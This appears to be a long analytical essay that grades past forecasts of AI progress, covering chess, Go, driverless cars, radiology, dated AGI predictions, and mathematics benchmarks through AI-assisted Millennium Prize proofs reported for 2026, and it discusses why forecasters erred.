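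They have also tried to explain the gap between test scores and useful products. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote, which proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Two agents might each succeed at 80% of a firm's tasks, but one that always fails at the same kinds of task is worth far more than one that fails unpredictably. The firm can give the tasks the first agent fails at to a person and trust the agent with the rest, whereas somebody has to check everything the second agent does.

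The argument from history is weakest where it assumes that AI will spread about as fast as earlier technologies, however capable it becomes. Electrified factories needed new wiring and new buildings, whereas AI reaches anyone with an internet connection. Companies also have to reorganise less to take on a capable worker than to adopt an unfamiliar tool, because they already know how to give a worker a job. An AI that could do everything a remote employee does might therefore spread much faster than the chatbots that came before it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest in fields such as medicine, where a person would still have to answer for the AI's work. *AI is not normal technology*, another critique, accepts that AI will spread slowly in such fields but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay understates how much it could change human life.

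Freelance work is a good place to look for early effects of AI, because clients on platforms such as Upwork already buy finished work from strangers online and have little to reorganise. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports a study of 49,610 Upwork freelancers by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. The study covers January 2021 to March 2026, including more than three years after the release of ChatGPT. Demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, work history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one as clients moved towards cheaper freelancers.

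A 7% fall in more than three years is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but clients may have kept hiring people because AI couldn't yet do the work. When the study's data ended, the best agent could complete only about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If that is why the fall was small, it is little evidence of how fast clients would adopt an AI that could do the work. The period after November 2026 will be a better test. If demand for the exposed kinds of work hardly falls over the next two years, even though agents can now do a large share of such projects, something other than ability must be holding adoption back.

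OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, gives some reason to expect work to change as well as shrink. It found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that clients were asking for new combinations of skills. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Early adaptation would look like this, though the market for AI projects can grow while demand for the work that AI replaces falls.

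### Impressive before useful

Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, says that models become "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict", but more useful only at the rate expected by people who think AGI is far off. Epoch AI thinks that the forecasts it examined for 2025 largely support his view, except that AI companies' revenue grew faster than either group expected.

The remark describes the record better than it predicts what comes next, because usefulness can lag for a long time and then rise quickly. Consider a client who gives each project to an AI first and hires a professional only if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p, an attempt costs a, and the professional charges P, then the client saves money on average when

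p × P > a

If an attempt costs $150, the most that the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend on a project, and checking the work is free, then at July's success rate of 15.8%, trying the AI first saves money only on projects priced above about $950. At November's rate of 41.3%, the threshold falls to about $363. The average project in the index costs $633, so trying the AI first on a project of that price would have lost money in July but saved money in November. On a typical $200 project, it would still lose money. Checking isn't free, which raises both thresholds, and the calculation assumes that the AI succeeds equally often at every price. But it shows how steady improvement in ability can bring almost no savings for a while and then large savings.

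The usefulness of AI so far is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The forecast that AGI is not coming soon differs from the forecast that it may come soon but take a long time to matter, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported the other. As the surveys define it, AGI can arrive before anyone has changed how they work. If few companies profit from AI this year, that may be because the systems are poor, because the companies haven't reorganised, or because the savings went to customers as lower prices. Only the first explanation bears directly on when AGI will arrive.

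The rise to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is evidence against the view that AI is stuck, and it should lead forecasters to expect AGI sooner. It is much weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument never depended on AI being stuck. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees, before very long, AI systems that chief executives could consult on most or all of their big decisions. The post's author finds it hard to see what is normal about that, but Narayanan can consistently expect such systems and also expect most companies to take decades to reorganise around them.

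The two forecasts are linked through funding. Developers pay for larger training runs partly out of revenue and partly with money from investors who expect more revenue later. If customers were slow to find uses for AI, developers would eventually have to cut their spending on computing power, which would delay AGI.

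## Predictions about games, driverless cars and radiology

Many older predictions about AI named a date that has now passed, so anyone can check them. The best-known ones are about chess, Go, driverless cars and reading medical scans. Some forecasters expected success decades too early, while others expected it years too late or not at all.

### Chess

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell; both were founders of AI research. They predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion unless the rules barred it, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints these forecasts. Simon and Newell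 admitted that they had very few examples to go on. One program could find proofs in logic, one played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess.

Eight years later, Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared the chess forecast with the existing programs. Newell and Simon's own program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and nobody had improved it since. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", Dreyfus wrote, two years before the deadline. He was right about the deadline. But he also thought that the harder kinds of intelligent activity would need an entirely different sort of computer, and chess programs improved without one. In 1967 he played a program by Richard Greenblatt and lost, as *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) recounts. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur,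 so the loss showed only that programs had reached the amateur level he had said they lacked in 1965.

*The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes a party in Edinburgh in August 1968 at which David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that it wouldn't. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

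Levy had made a bolder forecast in 1973, quoted on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap. He wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction, because he had seen no conceptual progress in more than two decades. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. Machines from Carnegie Mellon University beat two respected grandmasters in 1989, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997.

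Levy went wrong because he was looking for new ideas when programs were about to improve without many. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue, describes the change in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007). Early programmers tried to make the computer consider only the moves that a thoughtful person would. In the late 1970s David Slate and Larry Atkins succeeded with a program that considered every legal move, and it played much better on a faster machine. Later measurements showed that looking ahead one more ply (one player's move) added 200 to 300 points to a program's rating.

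Those figures allow a rough forecast. Slate and Atkins's program, running on a supercomputer, won a tournament among players rated 1800 to 2000, about 1,000 points below the world champion's level of about 2900. At 250 points a ply, closing that gap takes four more plies. A chess position offers about 38 moves, and with standard shortcuts each extra ply multiplies the work by the square root of that number. Four more plies therefore take 38² (about 1,400) times as much computing. If computing power doubles every 18 months to two years, that increase takes 16 to 21 years, so counting from 1978, a program would reach the champion's level between 1994 and 1999.

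The calculation relies on hindsight, because nobody in 1978 knew that the relationship would hold up to the top level of play. Hsu notes that improvements in judging positions also helped. Still, the calculation shows that forecasters by then had something to measure, which Simon had lacked in 1957.

Simon still defended the forecasts in a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and adding that he would make them again. He was right that a digital computer could become the best chess player in the world, but his date was thirty years too early. If he had given the chess forecast a 90% chance, his Brier score would have been 0.81.

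People on both sides also expected too much to follow from a win at chess. Kasparov said in 1989 that a computer able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays and know everything about history and literature, which he thought impossible. Simon and Newell expected the range of problems machines could handle to grow until it matched the range of the human mind. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could only play chess.

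### Go

Go is much harder to search than chess. A player has about 250 possible moves at each turn, and a stone has no fixed value for a program to count. From about 2005, programmers made rapid progress with Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out many partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that most often lead to a win.

By 2014 progress had slowed. In *Go-bot, go* (2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who worked on Go programs themselves, put the best ones at the level of a very strong amateur. One program, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional, but only with a head start of four stones. The three researchers believed programs would match the best players "eventually". Crazy Stone's author, Rémi Coulom, told Wired that year that a win without a head start was "maybe ten years" away, and added that he did not like to make predictions.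 The magazine's reporter thought even ten years might be too optimistic, and many Go players doubted it would ever happen. In the comments on a blog post that quotes the article, *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a reader asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, and another replied that people had surely tried "lots of buzzwords".

DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo search with two neural networks, one to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. It beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

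Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, wrote that experts had predicted it would take at least another ten years for a computer to beat a top Go professional. The evidence that experts agreed on this is thin. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, knew of no rigorous attempt to poll specialists, and found that they had disagreed. Michael Bowling, who had built a champion-level poker program, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Coulom's guess of ten years wasn't a terrible miss either. A forecaster who gives an event an even chance of happening within ten years, with the same chance each year, gives it about a 13% chance of happening within two.

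Some of the forecasts that used numbers did better. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and arrived at 2015, one year too early. In his 2007 article, Hsu relied on expected growth in computing power and predicted a machine of world-champion strength within ten years. His date was right, but partly by luck, because he expected a brute-force search like Deep Blue's to succeed and thought Monte Carlo methods would play no significant part.

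DeepMind also put far more resources into the problem than anyone had before. It had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while one or two people wrote Facebook's rival program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. Coulom's estimate of ten years may have been sensible for a field of small teams. Forecasting a technology partly means forecasting how much money and effort people will put into it, and a specialist in the technology may have no special insight into that.

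### Driverless cars

Companies and researchers were far too optimistic about driverless cars. In a 2015 TED talk, the roboticist Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, said that his eleven-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to ensuring he wouldn't need to. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists several bolder promises. In 2016 John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that most Lyft rides would be in autonomous cars by 2021 and that private car ownership would nearly end by 2025. Elon Musk promised a coast-to-coast autonomous drive in 2017 and a million robotaxis in 2020.

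Keenable lists 44 missed predictions across all AI topics, and only two were too pessimistic. A list of missed deadlines is bound to lean towards over-optimistic predictions, because somebody who wrongly says that a thing will never happen hasn't set a deadline.

The optimists were partly right. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a taxi service with no human driver to the public in part of the Phoenix area. A prediction that such a service would exist somewhere by the end of that year would have been correct, but the optimists had promised driverless cars on a larger scale.

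Waymo's service reached 14 US cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each area, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars. That is less than 1% of the million cars Musk had promised from Tesla. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that September, though the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

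Waymo still expands one area at a time. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions to its service areas in late October. In Dallas, Waymo opened rides to people on a waiting list in February and to everyone in August, when it had not yet started driverless tests on the city's freeways (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). In San Diego and Tampa, it went from the first public rides to open access in about six weeks, so each new city may now be taking less time.

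Developers of driverless cars have to deal with events too rare to practise on. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a company's cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance of driving m hundred million miles without a death would be e⁻ᵐ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers, the company therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death, and it has to start again if a software change alters how the cars drive. DeepMind, by contrast, could test AlphaGo without endangering anyone, in 500 games against other programs, of which it lost one.

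One serious accident can also end a business. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten.

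AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the profession kept growing. The number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. The advice was bad, because a student who followed it in 2016 would have given up a career that was in demand.

Hinton's forecast was about who would read scans better, so the number of radiologists doesn't settle it. In 2020 Google researchers reported that their program outperformed six radiologists at detecting breast cancer in mammograms. This is the sort of result Hinton had in mind, and it came within the five years he gave. But the program looked for one disease in one type of image, whereas a radiologist looks for hundreds of conditions, compares a scan with earlier ones, advises other doctors, and carries out some procedures. Hinton was wrong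 if he meant that deep learning would do better than radiologists at all of this work.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly about radiology, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The newspaper found that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and was using over 250 AI models. Its radiologists used AI to measure organs, sharpen images and flag suspicious scans for earlier attention, but a doctor still signed the report and was responsible for mistakes.

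### Which way the misses fell

| Forecast | Expected date | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is chess champion | By 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Levy, 1973: the same | Only in science fiction | 1997 | Too pessimistic |
| Hsu, 2007: Go at champion level | By 2017 | 2016 | About right |
| Coulom, 2014: a win at Go without a head start | About 2024 | 2015–2016 | 8 or 9 years too late |
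| Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides are autonomous | By 2021 | Not by late 2026 | At least 5 years too early |
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning beats radiologists | By 2021 | On some narrow tasks only | Too early |

The forecasters who underestimated AI were making predictions about games. A game has complete rules and a clear result, and a program can play itself millions of times without risk to anyone. Once programmers had a method that improved with more computing power, little else could slow progress. In driving and medicine, nobody can list every situation that might arise, the worst mistakes are rare, and someone is liable for them.

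Simon and Newell's chess forecast fits this pattern badly. Chess was as closed a task in 1957 as in 1997, yet they were thirty years too early. They had judged the whole problem by the parts that programs could manage first. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, described the same mistake in machine translation, where researchers solved many problems quickly and didn't realise that these were the simplest ones. A closed task can therefore remain unsolved for decades while nobody has a method that scales. After such a method appears, specialists who remember the slow years tend to expect slow progress to continue, as Levy did in 1973, just before the programs began to improve quickly. This revised pattern fits the cases better, but it was drawn from a few famous ones and needs testing on others. Mathematics is a good candidate because a computer can check a proof.

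Office writing doesn't fit either. Simon and Newell's example of a problem too vague for the methods of their day was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, "searching for words, not numbers". No rule defines a good policy, yet chatbots could draft one before robotaxis had reached most large American cities. A manager can correct a draft before anyone relies on it, which a passenger can't do with a car's decision to brake. How soon people can use AI for an open-ended task may depend more on whether someone can catch mistakes before they do harm than on how vague the task is.

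Liability and rare accidents mostly delay adoption. They are relevant to AI's ability, and therefore to when AGI will arrive, only in jobs that require very few serious mistakes, such as driving.

### Dated predictions of AGI

People have also been putting dates on AGI itself since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong notes that the set includes his own 2007 forecast of the year 2207, which he no longer stands by.

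Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). They found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts dated AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

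It can be rational to keep predicting that AGI is twenty years away. If AGI had a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median wait would always be about twenty years. But the chance of it not arriving in the seventy years after 1956 would then be only about 9%. The record therefore suggests that people who kept saying "twenty years" were too optimistic, at least in the earlier decades.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and concluded that expertise added nothing. This was a mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered. The spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. They had misread one that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were among five people who appeared in both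 groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the groups' predictions no longer look similar. People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

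In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but maintained that experts are poor at predicting AGI, since they disagree widely and many of their dates have already passed. Expert predictions are often fifty years apart, so most must be badly wrong. But AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that the spread of the predictions as a whole could still be informative. Armstrong and Sotala's remaining argument, that current predictions resemble the 15 that had already failed, is weak. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed by then, so the failures were bound to include few that had put AGI far in the future.

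The database also overrepresents people who wanted to publish a date. In 1973 Michie, who had bet against Levy, surveyed British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Almost all of them expected human-level systems to take more than twenty years, according to a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The survey covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, but it seems to have counted as a single entry in the database. The famous early forecasts were therefore much more optimistic than those of the typical researcher of the time, who correctly expected AGI to take more than twenty years.

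## Predictions about mathematics

Several groups have made forecasts on precisely worded questions about how good AI would become at mathematics, and most of the outcomes are now known. These outcomes also help test the pattern in the forecasts about games and driving.

### Competition problems

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group released MATH, a set of competition math problems that are not multiple choice. At least one person told them the set was pointless because machine learning was so far from solving such problems. The best system at the time got 6.9% of them right. That August the group opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes per question, to predict the best MATH score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

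The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that Google's model Minerva scored 50.3%, a result published the day the question closed. The forecasters had expected a score like that in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even their 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

Hypermind's software sometimes limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made them look more certain than they were. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, four years later. The contest's forecasters did somewhat overestimate progress on another test, which involved recognising images altered to fool the system.

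A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that researchers had tried very few models on MATH before the contest, so the low scores were weak evidence of what a serious attempt could achieve. Scores on a new benchmark can jump, as they did on Lambada, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Some forecasts for the following year were much better. Steinhardt made his in July 2022 by listing possible improvements, such as larger models and more mathematical training text, and estimating how many points each would add. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) places this at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below his median. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well.

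The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked for forecasts of the best score on the MATH benchmark in 2024. In an early round, superforecasters gave a 5% chance to a score above 55%, because they had not foreseen Minerva's result. They later raised their forecasts but gave the outcome a probability of only 9.3%, while domain experts gave it 21.4%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

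In the same tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs. Domain experts gave it 8.6%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave less than an 8% chance that a system built before the contest could win gold under exam conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance.

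In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. The Olympiad's president confirmed that DeepMind's model had earned 35 points out of 42, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access.

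| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | Below 8% | At least 0.85 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | At most 0.71 if he meant about 16% |

Yudkowsky did best, though he didn't predict gold either. He gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did, so by Bayes' rule someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much on such questions. If no AI had won gold, that person should have trusted Christiano more, but only by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano thought it reasonable to adjust by less than Bayes' rule implies, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

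The exact wording of the forecasts mattered even here. The IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to AI developers, required the winning system to be open source before the contest began, and neither company's system was. Yudkowsky had noticed that condition and forecast only that the technical ability would exist. Christiano also gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which is usually the sixth, and both models failed to solve the sixth problem in 2025.

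By early 2024 Aaronson had bet the computer scientist Ernest Davis $100 that an AI would win gold by 2026. The July 2025 result fits that prediction. Aaronson said at the time that GPT-4 still struggled with Olympiad problems, so he was relying more on the rate of improvement than on what models could already do.

However, a single contest is a noisy test. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold or won it easily. Christiano made a similar point in 2022, when he raised his estimate after noticing that solving four easy problems is sometimes enough for a gold medal.

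### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, uses much harder problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares them to problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. Each FrontierMath problem has an answer that a computer can check, so nobody has to grade a proof.

Late in 2024 the best score was 2%, until OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey of 421 people that was open at the time, from late November to January. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

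Forecasts that looked further ahead did badly. The outcomes in the last two columns are those that Todd reports.

| Forecaster, 2025 | Forecast | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% | 94% |
| Median expert on the panel | 75% by 2030 | 40% | 94% |
| Median member of the public | 50% by 2030 | 40% | 94% |

Todd made his forecast in August 2025, when o3's announced score was already 24%, so he expected a gain of only eight points in sixteen months. He was still more optimistic than most of the panel. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more by 2030, a level that models reached more than three years early.

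Respondents to the earlier survey had an easier task because they were forecasting only a year ahead and some had just seen the score jump from 2% to 24%. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd also forecast MATH well just after a jump. In both cases, people corrected their forecasts for a familiar benchmark after a surprise, but such corrections don't necessarily make forecasts more accurate over longer periods or for harder problems.

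### Unsolved problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. Forecasters often use the other six as a standard for AI because nobody could train a model on their answers.

Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. In a 2023 survey, the forecast was 27 years, or about 2050, and the forecast for proving theorems fit for top journals was 22 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The four-year difference may be noise, but the researchers had evidently not become more optimistic over the year.

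In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked their panel about an easier criterion to meet, that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives their figure for 2030 as 20%. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

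Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was much more optimistic in July 2025. Todd names him among the few who predicted the progress that followed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that each solution cost less than $2,000, but notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving.

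On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid in three dimensions can break down. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as its core shrinks, until the equations reach a singularity in finite time. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the Clay Institute accepts a solution to any of four versions of the problem, and that OpenAI's system proved the two that amount to a disproof. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours. OpenAI then had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step.

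The company had given its model all six open Millennium problems a week earlier, and the researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." So the surprise was shared by outside forecasters and people with access to the model.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how much the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. He adds that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and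 that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### What the questions required

These events meet the criteria for some of the forecasters' questions but not all. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), for example, requires an AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Only 17 people had made forecasts on it.

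| Forecast | What had to happen | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024: about 2054 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem | Yes, about 28 years early |
| Panel, 2025: 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI solves one or substantially assists | Yes, with both problems |
| Todd: 7% by the end of 2027 | AI solves a problem of this kind | Yes |
| Superforecasters, 2026: 10% by the end of the year | Another Millennium problem is solved | Yes |
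| Metaculus, 2024: December 2035 | An AI does so independently, and a journal publishes the proof | Not yet |

The Riemann proof might not count on Metaculus even after publication, because Claude assisted substantially but did not work independently. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

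Navier–Stokes is a better candidate, although credit for it is disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster says OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of that work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute affects how independent the result was, but not the answer to the panel's question, because AI would have substantially assisted either way.

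The panel's 60% chance by 2040 looks better than the survey's 2054 because an event in 2026 falls within the panel's window. But the panel didn't expect one so soon. If its 20% chance by 2030 is spread evenly from mid-2025 to the end of 2030, the chance by September 2026 is only about 5%. Schmidt's forecast can't be compared with these figures without a probability attached, although it has clearly held up better than Marcus's verdict.

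In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt stood to lose $750 or win $250, so the bet made sense only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding. He conceded in August 2026, although AI had still not done it, because he expected it to happen very soon. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar case. A January forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year seemed wrong by the summer, though the outcome was more ambiguous on a closer look.

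Litt said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that models in 2025 had an enormous amount of knowledge but seemed to lack some of the abilities mathematicians use. Models gained some of these abilities more easily than he had expected, and others turned out to be unnecessary because the models were so far ahead of people in other ways. Todd made a related mistake in thinking there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

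Both arguments failed because a model doesn't have to solve a problem the way a person would. A sceptic who predicts that a model will fail at a task because it lacks some ability therefore has to show that the task requires that ability, not just that people use it.

### Why mathematics went fast

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because software can score the attempts. A program can compare the answer to a contest problem with the known one, and Lean can check a new proof. Models can therefore train on a huge number of problems without a mathematician marking each attempt.

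Checking also makes it worthwhile to try many times. If each attempt at a proof independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and ten thousand are almost certain to produce one. A proof checker can then pick out a correct proof, whereas a company with ten thousand marketing plans would still have to work out which were good. OpenAI's agents exchanged millions of messages, so their attempts were not independent, but they could also explore many approaches at once.

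In a test on research problems reported by Scientific American, AI models were especially good at finding obscure references and trying well-worn techniques in new places. One model used a strategy that the mathematicians who posed the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

Automatic checking can't be the whole explanation, however. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that the team behind OpenAI's Olympiad result used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, rather than formal proof tools, and that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language. This gives some reason to expect similar methods to work where a computer can't check the answer. The case is weaker for work such as strategy, because managers agree about a strategy far less often than expert graders agree about a proof.

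Money also helped. The Navier–Stokes effort cost millions of dollars in computing, and few companies would spend that much on a single problem in accounting or law. As with Go, forecasters had to predict the spending as well as the methods.

### How far the success carries over

Forecasts can also be checked against what happens, and AI has improved quickly at forecasting too. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by July 2026 AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on one benchmark, and that in August they held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. He works with a company that builds such agents, but the tournament's scores are public.

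Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, also rose quickly in 2026, even though such projects have no equivalent of a proof checker. The best score is still less than half the best score on FrontierMath.

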